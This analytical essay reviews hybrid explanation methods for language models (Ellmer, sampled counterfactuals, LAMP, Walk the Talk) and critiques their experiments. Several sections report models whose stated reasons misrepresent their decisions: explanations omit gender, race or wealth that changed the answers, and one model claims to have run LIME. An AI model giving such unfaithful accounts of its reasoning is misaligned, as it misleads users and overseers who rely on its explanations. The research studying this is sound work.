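CERTA did best in the experiments. Suppose the language model has decided that records $u$ and $v$ do not match. CERTA looks for a *support record* $w$ that the model does match with $v$. It copies attribute values from $w$ into $u$, in growing combinations, until the answer flips to a match, then repeats the procedure with other support records and counts the flips. An attribute's score is its probability of necessity, and the counterfactual explanation is the set of attributes with the highest probability of sufficiency:

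$$\text{necessity}(a) = \frac{\text{flips in which } a \text{ was changed}}{\text{all flips}} \qquad \text{sufficiency}(A) = \frac{\text{flips after changing the set } A}{\text{times } A \text{ was changed}}$$

Ellmer adds a preliminary stage:

1. Ask the model for its decision and a score for every feature, under three different prompts. One describes only the task, one asks for a chain of thought, and one includes ten worked examples (five matches and five non-matches). A feature is either a whole attribute, such as the price, or a single word.
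2. Take the $k$ highest-scoring features from each reply. For attributes, $k$ is half the number of features. For words, it is five.
3. Count how often each feature appears in the three lists and keep the $k$ most frequent.
4. Add up the attribution scores of the features on this shortlist. If the sum does not exceed 0.5, increase $k$ and try again, until it does or the list includes every feature.
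5. Run CERTA, LEMON or MINUN on the shortlist alone.

The team does not say whose attribution scores it adds up in step 4. They are most likely the language model's own, because the post-hoc method has not yet run. If so, a total of 0.5 is easy to reach. In the team's illustration, which compares two Nikon cameras, the camera's model name in one of the records scores 0.7 by itself. The rule would enlarge the list only when the language model had given low scores to everything on it.

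For an invented example, take a camera listing with eight attributes: brand, model, sensor, resolution, lens mount, colour, price and warranty. The language model has decided that it does not match a listing from another shop. Here $k$ is four, and the three prompts might give these lists:

| Prompt | Four highest-scoring attributes |
|---|---|
| Task description only | model, brand, sensor, resolution |
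| Chain of thought | model, sensor, resolution, lens mount |
| Worked examples | model, brand, sensor, price |

The model name and the sensor get three votes each, and the brand and the resolution get two each, so these four attributes form the shortlist. With one support record, all eight attributes give $2^8 = 256$ combinations of values to copy, while the shortlist gives $2^4 = 16$. The three prompts bring the total to 19 calls, 93% fewer than 256.

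Most of this reduction comes from the fact that the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of attributes. Halving the list barely helps a method that removes one attribute at a time, as the next table shows. All the shortlist figures include the three prompts.

| Attributes | Every combination, all attributes | Every combination, shortlist | One at a time, all attributes | One at a time, shortlist |
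|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 64 | 11 | 7 | 7 |
| 8 | 256 | 19 | 9 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 35 | 11 | 9 |

The saving in tokens is somewhat smaller than the saving in calls, because the prompt with ten worked examples is much longer than a plain request to compare two records. Real post-hoc methods also rarely try every combination.

### When the decisive attribute is not on the list

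In the example, one of the three prompts named the price, but the vote excluded it. If the language model was reacting only to the price, none of the 16 combinations flips the answer, so CERTA has no flips to count.

The result depends on how step 4 is read. If the threshold applies to the model's own scores, the shortlist has already passed it, and Ellmer stops without producing an explanation. If the threshold applies to CERTA's scores, their sum is zero, so the shortlist grows until it includes the price. In either case, someone looking at the results could notice that something had gone wrong.

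A partial omission is harder to notice. Suppose the answer flips if the price changes, but also if the model name and the sensor change together. CERTA's necessity scores are then as follows:

| Attributes tested | Price | Model | Sensor | Each other attribute tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight (160 flips in 256 combinations) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Shortlist of four (4 flips in 16 combinations) | not tested | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

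An attribute that makes no difference scores 0.50, because it is among the changed attributes in half of all flips. The full search correctly ranks the price first. The shortlisted search gives perfect scores to the model name and the sensor, and its counterfactual changes both. That counterfactual is valid because it does flip the answer, but a seller who relied on this explanation would not learn that changing the price alone was enough.

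The threshold does not help here because the model's own scores for the shortlist and CERTA's scores (3.00 in total) are both well above 0.5.

### What the experiments found

The team tested Ellmer with ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on ten datasets. Seven are standard benchmarks of products, beers and restaurants. Because the models might have seen those in training, the team had another language model generate two more, of fictional books and car parts. The tenth, FakER, is a stress test in which every record has 105 attributes. The team ran every experiment five times, with randomness in the models' replies turned off.

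To measure faithfulness, the team used the area under a feature-removal curve (smaller is better), with the F1 score of the model's matching decisions in place of its probability and six steps from 10% to 90% of the features. These are the averages over the ten datasets, with a range for the three prompts:

| Model and feature type | Self-explanation | CERTA | Ellmer with CERTA | LEMON | Ellmer with LEMON |
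|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5, attributes | 0.15–0.24 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| ChatGPT-5, words | 0.13–0.17 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1, attributes | 0.21–0.32 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1, words | 0.20–0.29 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Claude 4.6, attributes | 0.18–0.23 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Claude 4.6, words | 0.13–0.19 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

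Ellmer is much closer in faithfulness to the full post-hoc methods than to the self-explanations that supplied its shortlists. It never beats the method it restricts, and across 60 combinations of model, dataset and feature type, the full methods kept a small but statistically significant lead over the hybrids. Ellmer's advantage over CERTA and LEMON is therefore that it needs less computation. As with MExGen, the removal test somewhat favours all four methods over self-explanations.

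Some of the published figures look like copying errors. For the post-hoc and hybrid methods, all 40 of Llama's attribute scores are identical to its 40 word scores, and all 40 of Claude's attribute scores are identical to ChatGPT-5's 40 word scores. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce such matches, so the table probably contains four independent sets of results for these methods, not six. The gap between these methods and the self-explanations is large in all four sets. The much smaller gap between Ellmer and the full methods is less certain, particularly if the significance tests used the duplicated numbers.

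Counterfactuals from self-explanations had an average validity between 0.62 and 0.83, depending on the model, the prompt and the feature type. MINUN averaged 0.81 to 0.91, and Ellmer with MINUN scored 0.02 lower in every case. CERTA and Ellmer with CERTA scored 1.00 on every dataset. CERTA builds its counterfactuals from flips it has already observed, so it would score 1.00 with any shortlist that allowed it to find a flip.

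The team also reports that Ellmer's attribution scores agree better with its counterfactuals than CERTA's do. They measure agreement as the share of the total attribution score that belongs to the attributes the counterfactual changes. At the attribute level, this share rose from 0.49 to 0.71 for ChatGPT-5 and from 0.50 to 0.85 for Claude. But a shortlist tends to raise the share automatically, since fewer attributes have scores and the counterfactual can change only those. In the camera example, the full search gives the price 0.80 out of a total of 4.50, a share of 18%. The shortlisted search gives the model name and the sensor 2.00 out of 3.00, a share of 67%, even though it missed the price and its explanation is worse.

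The team makes two different claims about cost, and both remain in the version published in the *Proceedings of the VLDB Endowment*. According to the abstract, Ellmer reduces cost by "up to an order of magnitude", but according to the results section, it needs "one to two orders of magnitude fewer tokens" than the post-hoc methods. The team plots the token counts without listing them, so a factor of about ten is the safer figure to quote. The size of the records probably explains part of the spread. Nine of the datasets have only three to eight attributes per record, so shortlisting half of them saves little. But the records in these datasets average between 10 and 229 words and word fragments, and Ellmer initially tests only five of those.

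### The stress test and the wrong answers

A shortlist should help most on FakER, where each record has 105 attributes to test, but the self-explanations were also least stable on that dataset. Agreement between the rankings from different prompts was measured with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For ChatGPT-5, the averages were about 0.6 over all datasets but 0.21 to 0.24 on FakER. For Claude, they were 0.31 to 0.37 over all datasets and 0.08 to 0.18 on FakER. When the prompts agree this little, a vote between them is not much better than choosing attributes at random.

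All the methods did worse on FakER. With whole attributes, the removal areas were 0.39 to 0.78 for self-explanations, 0.12 to 0.18 for CERTA and 0.14 to 0.20 for Ellmer with CERTA. The team's statement that post-hoc and hybrid scores are "consistently below 0.1" is therefore true of most datasets but not of this one. The shortlist worsened LEMON's results more, raising its area for Claude with single words from 0.15 to 0.23. Halving the list to 52 attributes also still leaves about 4.5 million billion combinations, too many to search exhaustively, so the post-hoc method has to sample with or without a shortlist.

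Claude's self-explanations were far less faithful when it matched records incorrectly than when it matched them correctly. The difference in removal area was 0.47 with the plain prompt and 0.48 with chain of thought, but only 0.09 with worked examples. Self-explanations from ChatGPT-5 and Llama showed almost no difference. The post-hoc methods and Ellmer also showed almost none for any of the three models. People often want an explanation because they suspect a mistake, so the hybrid's consistency is a real advantage over Claude's unaided self-explanations.

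It also raises a doubt about the shortlist. With two of the three prompts, Claude's explanations of its wrong answers were very poor, yet the shortlists drawn from those explanations worked as well as ever. This may be because a shortlist only has to contain the right members, so errors in their order don't matter as they would in a ranking, or because almost any shortlist would have worked.

### Would another shortlist do as well?

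The obvious control is a random shortlist of the same length, and the team does not report one. Such a list could do surprisingly well. If one of eight attributes is decisive, a random four include it half the time. If any of three attributes could flip the answer, a random four include at least one of them in 93% of cases:

$$1 - \binom{5}{4}\Big/\binom{8}{4} = 1 - \frac{5}{70} \approx 0.93$$

A random list would be a much weaker baseline at the word level. Five words drawn at random from a camera record of 229 words would include a particular word about 2% of the time. Ellmer's good scores with single words are therefore better evidence that self-explanations help, but the removal test weakens that evidence too. Its first step removes 10% of the words, or about 23 in such a record. These include the whole shortlist and about 18 other words, and the team does not specify how it ranked words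 outside the shortlist.

A harder test would compare the model's shortlist with one based on differences in the text. For two records that supposedly do not match, a few lines of ordinary code can list the attributes whose values differ, without calling a language model. There is some reason to think that this list would resemble the model's. In a longer preprint version of *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, the team asked each model 20 times how it had arrived at its scores. Claude consistently described a simple rule in which attributes on which the records disagree get positive scores, attributes on which they agree get negative ones, and general knowledge about the kind of product determines the size. ChatGPT-5 mostly claimed to have run LIME and gave the formula, but in several replies it called its numbers "illustrative placeholders". Llama gave a different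 account almost every time.

These descriptions are self-explanations, so they may be wrong. But if Claude's description is roughly right, much of its contribution to the shortlist is a comparison of two strings, which ordinary software can do with very little compute. Claude would still add the knowledge that a different model number matters more than a different colour, though a fixed list of important attributes, written once by a person for each dataset, might supply that too.

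The team also did not compare Ellmer with post-hoc methods limited to the same number of tokens; it ran those methods in full. A fair test would let CERTA use as many tokens as Ellmer, including those for the three prompts, to try a random sample of combinations of all the attributes. Perturbation can also produce its own shortlist, as in MExGen's first pass over whole sentences. If one of these alternatives matched Ellmer with the same number of tokens, the self-explanation would be unnecessary.

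In the published results, searching a shortlist takes much less computation than searching everything and lowers measured faithfulness only slightly. However, the results do not show whether the model's own explanation is a good source for the shortlist. The sensitivity analysis does not settle this, because changing the threshold made almost no difference to Ellmer with CERTA. That could mean either that the self-explanations nearly always name the right attributes or that the choice of attributes hardly matters.

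### Letting the model write the perturbation

A deletion method can only remove what is there, and CERTA needs a database of other records to copy from. A language model can write a new version of the text, such as "Slow but mediocre". Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, use this ability in a hybrid that checks the model's proposals:

1. Ask the model to rewrite the text so that its own answer would change.
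2. Give the rewritten text to the model as a new case.
3. If the answer has changed, keep the rewritten text as the explanation. If not, go back to step 1.

The procedure needs a high *temperature* (the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are), because at zero the model would produce the same failed rewrite every time.

How many tries this takes depends on $p$, the probability that a single try succeeds. Randl and colleagues introduce a formula for estimating the number of tries. The standard calculation assumes that every try has the same chance of success, independently of the others. Let $E$ be the expected number. The first try always happens, and with probability $1-p$ it fails and the process starts again:

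$$E = 1 + (1-p)\,E \quad\Longrightarrow\quad E = \frac{1}{p}$$

The probability of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. To reach a success rate of $c$, one therefore needs

$$K \ge \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

An earlier study gives realistic values for $p$. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, asked three small open models for one counterfactual per text. One task was to sort 200 official food recalls into six classes of hazard, and the other was to label 200 excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. The last two columns of this table apply the formulas above to the validity they measured:

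| Task and model | Validity of a single try | Expected tries | Tries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food recalls, Gemma 2B | 0.11 | 9.1 | 26 |
| Food recalls, Gemma 7B | 0.41 | 2.4 | 6 |
| Food recalls, Llama 3 8B | 0.29 | 3.4 | 9 |
| Film reviews, Gemma 2B | 0.39 | 2.6 | 7 |
| Film reviews, Gemma 7B | 0.95 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Film reviews, Llama 3 8B | 0.94 | 1.1 | 2 |

These estimates are optimistic because they treat all texts as equally difficult. Suppose half of the food recalls have a success probability of 0.50 and the other half 0.08. The average is 0.29, as for Llama 3, but the expected number of tries is 2 for the easy half and 12.5 for the hard half, which averages 7.25 instead of 3.4. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026), a general study of repeated sampling, accounts for this by giving each question its own success probability, which also varies with temperature. For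 some texts the probability may be close to zero, so the procedure needs a limit on the number of tries.

In the failures on food recalls, all three models usually identified the important word but did not replace it with something that would change the class. The Gemma models tended to put "salmonella" in bold type instead of changing it, and Llama replaced it with "E. coli", which belongs to the same class of biological hazards. Sampling again helps if the model sometimes gets the edit right, but a model that has misunderstood the request will mostly repeat its mistake. Randl and colleagues suggest naming the class that the new text should belong to, which would probably save more tries than raising the temperature.

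In the 2025 study, which covered models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and three classification tasks, sampling counterfactuals and checking them was on average 16 times faster than SHAP. This speedup was measured for a complete hybrid, but SHAP is among the slowest methods available. Each try takes two calls, one to write the text and one to check it, so a success probability of 0.29 means about seven calls on average. Occlusion needs 19 calls for an 18-word text. At a success probability of 0.11, a counterfactual takes about 18 calls, nearly as many as occlusion. Counterfactuals and occlusion also produce different kinds of explanation.

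### Valid but not minimal

A useful counterfactual should change the model's answer while changing as little of the text as possible. If the model rewrites "Slow but superb" as "A dreadful waste of an evening", the label will flip, but we can't tell which word was responsible.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), a paper from the language-processing conference EMNLP, tests whether models can do this. The researchers used tables of data with few features and two possible answers. They first collected the model's prediction for every case in the table, which showed them the smallest edit that would change each answer. Then they asked the model for a counterfactual and, separately, for a minimal one. The experiments covered seven models and three datasets, according to a summary in the newsletter harrymayne1. When the models were free to make any change, they almost always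 gave valid counterfactuals, but the changes were often far larger than necessary. When asked for minimal changes, they typically made edits too small to flip the answer.

This result limits what sampling and checking can achieve. The check removes edits that are too small but not those that are too large, so by itself it favours large edits. In the 2024 study, the size of the valid edits varied with the task and the model. Randl and colleagues measured how much of the original wording the valid counterfactuals kept, on a scale where 1 means an identical text. Counterfactuals for food recalls scored 0.94 to 0.97, so the successful edits were small. Those for film reviews scored 0.85 with Llama 3 and only 0.53 with Gemma 2B.

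More perturbation could fix this. One option is to collect several valid counterfactuals and keep the shortest edit, which multiplies the number of tries. Another, which takes less computation, is to start with one valid counterfactual and undo its changes one at a time, keeping each reversal that preserves the new answer. If the model proposes "Slow and mediocre", restoring "but" gives "Slow but mediocre". If the model still classifies that as negative, the change from "but" to "and" was unnecessary. One pass over a rewrite with $m$ changes takes $m$ further calls. Neither study tested this combination, so its actual computational demands and benefit are unknown.

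Repeated checking can also produce false successes if the model's answers are random. Suppose an ineffective edit appears to flip the answer 2% of the time by chance. After 26 such edits, the probability of at least one false success is 41%. Rechecking the chosen counterfactual several times solves this with little extra computation.

As with Ellmer, a further control would show whether the method needs self-explanation. A different language model could write the counterfactuals, with the same number of tries, while the original model checks them. In the prediction experiments by Mayne and colleagues, explanations written by other models kept most of their value, so counterfactuals written by another model might well succeed about as often as the original model's own. The method would then be just as fast, but its speed would come from general skill at rewriting text, not from any information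 the model has about its own decisions.

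## Can the reasons a model states be tested by varying them?

Ellmer and the methods that generate counterfactuals all change the model's input. Another hybrid method, *LAMP* (Local Attribution Mapping Probe), keeps the input and changes the reasons. Chen, Ko and colleagues (2026) ask a model how much each of its reasons counted, alter those amounts, and have the model judge the same text again with the altered list included.

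They compare the method to questioning a house buyer who has listed her priorities, such as the price, the garden and the local schools. If 50 clones of her, each with slightly different priorities, said how likely they were to make an offer, the pattern in their replies would indicate which priorities affect the decision.

### How LAMP works

1. Ask the model for the probability of a label and for five reasons, each with an importance weight. Do this ten times, which gives 50 reasons with many near-duplicates.
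2. Show the model the text and all 50 reasons, and ask it to merge them into five factors.
3. Ask for a probability and a weight for each of the five factors.
4. Multiply each weight by a random number between $1-\delta$ and $1+\delta$. Send the model the text, the factors and the new weights, and record the new probability. Do this 50 times.
5. Fit a linear surrogate that predicts the probability from the weights.

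This takes about 62 calls per text. The 50 calls in step 4 don't depend on one another, so Chen and colleagues sent them all at once and got the results in 1.2 seconds on average.

The merging in step 2 is necessary because a surrogate with 50 coefficients can match about 50 results almost perfectly, whatever those results are. Chen and colleagues compared surrogates with five and 50 factors using a score that rewards fit and penalises extra coefficients, and the five-factor version scored better overall.

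For the film review "Slow but superb", suppose the model names only two factors, the praise (weight 0.8) and the slow pace (weight 0.4). We change each weight by 25% in either direction and get these invented replies:

| Weight of praise | Weight of pace | Reported probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.88 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.84 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.78 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.70 |

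The best linear fit is

$$\hat p = 0.68 + 0.30\,w_{\text{praise}} - 0.30\,w_{\text{pace}}$$

so adding 0.1 to the weight of the praise raises the reported probability by about 0.03. The fit reproduces 98% of the variation in the five probabilities. This share is called $R^2$.

### How far to change the weights

If the changes are too small, randomness in the model's replies hides their effect. If they are too large, a straight line may no longer fit. Chen and colleagues express the trade-off as an expected squared error:

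$$\text{MSE}(\delta) = \frac{1}{36}\lVert H\rVert_F^2\,\delta^4 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n\,\delta^d} \qquad\qquad \delta^* = \left(\frac{9\,d\,\sigma^2}{n\,\lVert H\rVert_F^2}\right)^{\frac{1}{4+d}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of factors, $n$ the number of perturbations and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. $\lVert H\rVert_F$ measures the curvature of the relation between weights and probability. The first term is the error from curvature, the second the error from noise, and $\delta^*$ is the radius that minimizes their sum.

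Take five factors, 50 perturbations, noise of $\sigma = 0.05$ and a curvature of 1. Then

$$\delta^* = \left(\frac{9 \times 5 \times 0.0025}{50 \times 1}\right)^{1/9} = 0.00225^{1/9} \approx 0.51$$

| Radius | Error from curvature | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0001 | 0.0512 | 0.0513 |
| 0.51 | 0.0018 | 0.0015 | 0.0033 |
| 1.00 | 0.0278 | 0.0001 | 0.0278 |

Because of the ninth root, the best radius changes slowly. Doubling the curvature only lowers it to 0.44.

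The formula is a rough guide, because Chen and colleagues derived the noise term for a simpler estimator, an average of nearby results, and applied it to the linear fit by analogy. They also estimate the curvature from the same perturbations, so they use the formula after generating them, to discard any that went too far. They report that this raised $R^2$ by 0.01 to 0.16. But in two of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, $R^2$ rose even though their variance figures imply that they discarded nothing.

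### How much the weights explain

Chen and colleagues tested four models on three tasks: labelling film reviews as positive or negative, separating harmless from controversial prompts (Pseudo-Harmful), and detecting hateful text (HateBenchSet). These are the average values of $R^2$:

| Model | Film reviews | Pseudo-Harmful | HateBenchSet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
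| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Mistral Large | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Five columns of random numbers would on average explain about 10% of the variation in 51 results, so the lowest values in the table are only slightly better than chance.

Chen and colleagues attribute the low values mainly to the model's confidence. When a model is nearly certain of a label, its probability hardly changes whatever weights it receives, which leaves little variation to explain. Their data fit this account. For GPT-4.1-mini on film reviews, $R^2$ was 0.59 when the probability was between 0.2 and 0.8, and 0.39 when it was more extreme. They also tested for curvature and found no significant departure from a straight line in 466 of 529 surrogates. But the results for each surrogate were few and noisy, so the test could easily miss a curve.

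### Following an instruction or revealing a reason

Chen and colleagues write that their aim "is not to validate whether the factors are causally correct", and they warn against using the surrogate to explain the mechanism behind an answer. But they make stronger claims in the abstract, where they promise to reveal how much the stated factors "steer the model's decisions", and in the conclusion, where they call these factors "bona-fide control dials".

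The experiment supports the cautious version, because a model's response to a weight it is given may be unrelated to how it reached its first answer. Suppose a famous director's name decided the label, but the model listed only the praise and the pace. If the model were then told that the praise counts for 1.0, it would probably still report a higher probability, because the instruction implies it. LAMP would return a good linear fit and a large coefficient for a factor that played no part in the original answer.

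One way to check this is to send the model the same factors and weights with a different review, or with no review. If the probabilities changed in the same way, the surrogate would describe how the model responds to lists of weights in general. Chen and colleagues do not report such a control.

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the weights a model states match the weights behind its choices. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 imaginary people. One of them, for example, always chose between two condos according to five features with random weights. The training examples included the choices but not the weights. The researchers then estimated from new choices how heavily each model weighed every feature, and asked the model in separate sessions to state its weights. The stated and estimated weights had a correlation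 of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The weights stated by the original models hardly correlated with the same estimates (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense does not explain the result. Further training on correct reports for half of the people raised the correlation for the other half to about 0.75.

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) studied preferences that models already have. Four models, each with and without extended reasoning, chose between pairs of options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. A simple regression fitted to a model's earlier choices predicted 80% of its new ones. The attribute the model named as most important matched the regression's in only 61% of cases. The regression is an approximation, so some of the mismatches may come from errors in the regression.

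Stated weights therefore contain information about a model's choices, but they are often wrong. LAMP starts from these weights without checking them in this way.

### The test on rewritten texts

In the slides for their conference talk, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the surrogate might work only for artificial changes to the weights. To test this, they had a language model rewrite each text with more emphasis on some factors and less on others. They then gave the rewritten text to the model under study, which reported a new probability and new weights. The surrogate predicted a probability from the new weights, and the error is the squared difference between that prediction and the probability the model reported.

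For the film review, the rewritten text might be "Slightly slow but superb". If the model reports weights of 0.9 and 0.3 and a probability of 0.90, the surrogate predicts 0.68 + 0.27 − 0.09 = 0.86, and the error is 0.0016.

Chen and colleagues put LIME and SHAP through a similar procedure with words as the features. Lower is better:

| Task | Method | GPT | Gemini | Claude | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
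| Film reviews | LAMP | 0.030 | 0.028 | 0.043 | 0.009 |
| | SHAP | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.019 | 0.010 |
| | LIME | 0.361 | 0.721 | 0.572 | 0.617 |
| Pseudo-Harmful | LAMP | 0.019 | 0.007 | 0.076 | 0.021 |
| | SHAP | 0.038 | 0.246 | 0.156 | 0.126 |
| | LIME | 0.424 | 0.242 | 0.263 | 0.394 |
| HateBenchSet | LAMP | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.050 | 0.004 |
| | SHAP | 0.080 | 0.172 | 0.082 | 0.173 |
| | LIME | 0.305 | 0.149 | 0.129 | 0.194 |

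LAMP had the lowest error of the three methods in 10 of the 12 settings. SHAP did better in the other two, film reviews with GPT-4.1-mini and with Claude. Chen and colleagues call SHAP's advantage marginal and not statistically significant because its errors varied so much. But with Claude, SHAP's error was less than half of LAMP's. Each of LAMP's ten leads over SHAP is also smaller than the spread they report for SHAP's errors.

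LIME did worse on film reviews than a baseline that always predicts 0.5, and the set-up probably explains this. Chen and colleagues gave it 50 perturbations and no limit on the number of words with a coefficient. Film reviews can run to hundreds of words, and the fit then has more coefficients to estimate than results to estimate them from. The comparison also used different texts for each method, because a method's coefficients determined how its texts were rewritten.

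The rewriting test answers part of the objection. The model isn't told what weights to use for the rewritten text, so the link between weights and probability doesn't come only from following instructions. But the model supplies both the weights and the probability that the surrogate predicts from them, so it would also pass if it reached its decision first and then produced weights to fit.

The comparison also lacks a simple baseline that repeats the model's original probability. This baseline would predict well when a light edit barely changes the model's answer, as may often happen. If the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.90, for example, the error is 0.0025, lower than any of LAMP's averages in the table. Chen and colleagues did include a "mean" baseline taken from the surrogate, but it did worse than always predicting 0.5 in seven of the 12 settings, so it was probably far from the original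 probability.

A better test would make a known change to one factor in the text and compare the resulting change in probability with the surrogate's prediction, without asking the model for new weights. The edits would also have to isolate that factor better. In one published example, the rewriting changed "thoroughly uninteresting" to "somewhat engaging", which alters the reviewer's opinion as well as the emphasis.

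A good linear fit doesn't guarantee good predictions either. Chen and colleagues compared LAMP with integrated gradients, a method that uses the model's internals, on two open Qwen models. LAMP had the higher $R^2$ (0.41 against 0.26 on the smaller model), but its error on rewritten inputs was five to six times as large, though that difference was not statistically significant.

### Agreement with physicians

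Chen and colleagues also checked whether the coefficients had the sign people would expect. On the three text tasks, agreement ranged from 0.60 to 0.84. On 13 published case files in gastroenterology, average agreement with three specialists was 0.697 for GPT-4.1-mini, 0.645 for Claude, 0.624 for Gemini and 0.461 for Mistral. Agreement among the specialists themselves was 0.635.

Two models exceed 0.635, and Chen and colleagues conclude from this that the method captures a signal "at least as factually valid as the physicians' own judgments". Thirteen cases is a small sample for this claim, and the margin for Claude is only 0.01. Agreement with experts is also evidence of plausibility, not of faithfulness. A model with medical knowledge will output a higher probability of a disease when told to give more weight to a typical symptom, whether or not that symptom influenced its diagnosis.

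### Changing the facts instead of the weights

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) test stated reasons by changing the facts in the question. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose the better-qualified of two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man (A) and a 26-year-old woman (B). Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations often mentioned skills and age but never gender. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, the model chose candidate A, now a woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

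Their method compares two numbers for every *concept* in a question, such as the candidates' ages or genders. One is the *causal concept effect* (CE), the average change in the model's answers when the concept changes:

$$\text{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{C}'|}\sum_{c' \in \mathbb{C}'} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\bigr) \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

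Here $x_{c \to c'}$ is the question with the concept's value $c$ changed to $c'$, $\mathbb{C}'$ is the set of alternative values, and $Y$ is the answer. The other number, the *explanation-implied effect* (EE), is the share of explanations that present the concept as a reason. Faithfulness is the correlation between CE and EE across the concepts in a question.

For the nursing question, the original answers were 26% A and 74% B, and the swap changed them to 70% and 30%. The effect of gender is therefore

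$$0.70\,\ln\frac{0.70}{0.26} + 0.30\,\ln\frac{0.30}{0.74} \approx 0.42$$

and its explanation-implied effect is 0.

A second language model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts, sorts them into categories, edits the questions and decides which concepts each explanation cites. An edit either replaces a concept's value or removes it. Matton and colleagues collected 50 responses to each version of a question, or about 500 to 570 per original question, compared with LAMP's 62 calls.

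Even 50 responses give a noisy estimate, so they pool information across questions with a *Bayesian hierarchical model*. For each edit, they model the odds of each answer $y$ against a reference answer $y_b$:

$$\ln\frac{P(Y=y)}{P(Y=y_b)} = \alpha_y + \beta_y I \qquad \beta_y \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, \sigma_K)$$

The indicator $I$ is 1 for the edited question and 0 for the original, so $\beta_y$ is the effect of the edit. All concepts in a category $K$, such as social identity, share the same $\sigma_K$. If identity strongly affects the answers to many questions, $\sigma_K$ is large, which makes large effects of identity more probable for other questions. The distribution is centred on zero, so it builds in no assumption about which answer an edit favours.

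A similar step pools the correlations across questions, because a correlation computed from only three or four concepts is very unstable. Scores for single questions remain very uncertain even after pooling. For one question put to GPT-4o, the correlation computed directly from the published CE and EE values is −0.50, while the pooled estimate is −0.34, with a 90% credible interval from −0.92 to 0.28.

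### The hidden influences

Matton and colleagues took 30 questions from a version of BBQ, a test for social bias, and 30 patient cases from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. These are the average faithfulness scores, with 90% credible intervals:

| Dataset | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 0.75 (0.42–1.00) | 0.56 (0.24–0.86) | 0.62 (0.28–0.91) |
| MedQA | 0.50 (0.18–0.77) | 0.34 (0.05–0.65) | 0.30 (0.01–0.59) |

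The oldest model scored highest on both, but the intervals overlap too much to establish a ranking. To check the method, Matton and colleagues separately examined five BBQ questions where the text states the answer, such as who stayed in the car. All three models scored 0.95 on these.

The individual concepts are more informative than the averages:

| Question and model | Concept | Effect on the answer | Share of explanations citing it |
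|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two volunteers is incompetent? (GPT-4o) | Their wealth | 0.64 | 0% |
| | Their tasks | 0.03 | 100% |
| Who was trying to buy drugs? (GPT-4o) | Race and gender | 1.24 | 0% |
| | Their actions | 0.07 | 100% |
| Treatment for an eating disorder (Claude) | Mental state on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| | Vital signs | 0.07 | 100% |
| Which drug caused the symptoms? (Claude) | Living conditions | 1.32 | 16% |
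| | Physical examination | 0.05 | 100% |

In the drugs question, a Black man fidgets with his pockets and a White woman asks about prices. GPT-4o almost always declined to choose between them. With race and gender removed, it named the person asking about prices 95% of the time, up from 8%. Matton and colleagues interpret this as the influence of safety training, which makes a model cautious when a question mentions social groups, though the edit shows only that mentioning these groups mattered. When the researchers swapped the two people's race and gender, so that a Black man was asking about prices, GPT-4o named that person more than three times as often as it had named the woman. GPT-4o's explanations mentioned neither influence.

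The eating-disorder case is similar. Claude chose cognitive-behavioural therapy for a patient described as "alert and oriented", but most often chose in-patient psychiatric care when that phrase was removed. The change may be medically sound, but a doctor reading the explanations would conclude that the vital signs had affected the choice and the patient's mental state had not.

A model can also score high when its explanations rarely cite a factor that affected its answers. On the volunteers question, GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 because the tasks had a large effect and every explanation cited them. Wealth had an effect of 0.28, but only 2% of the explanations cited it.

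### Where concept edits fail

Removing a concept is a poor test of its influence when the rest of the text still implies it. In the eating-disorder case, deleting the word "anorexic" had almost no effect on any model, probably because the patient's refusal of meals and her remarks about her weight imply the same thing. Matton and colleagues suggest changing related concepts together, but did not test this.

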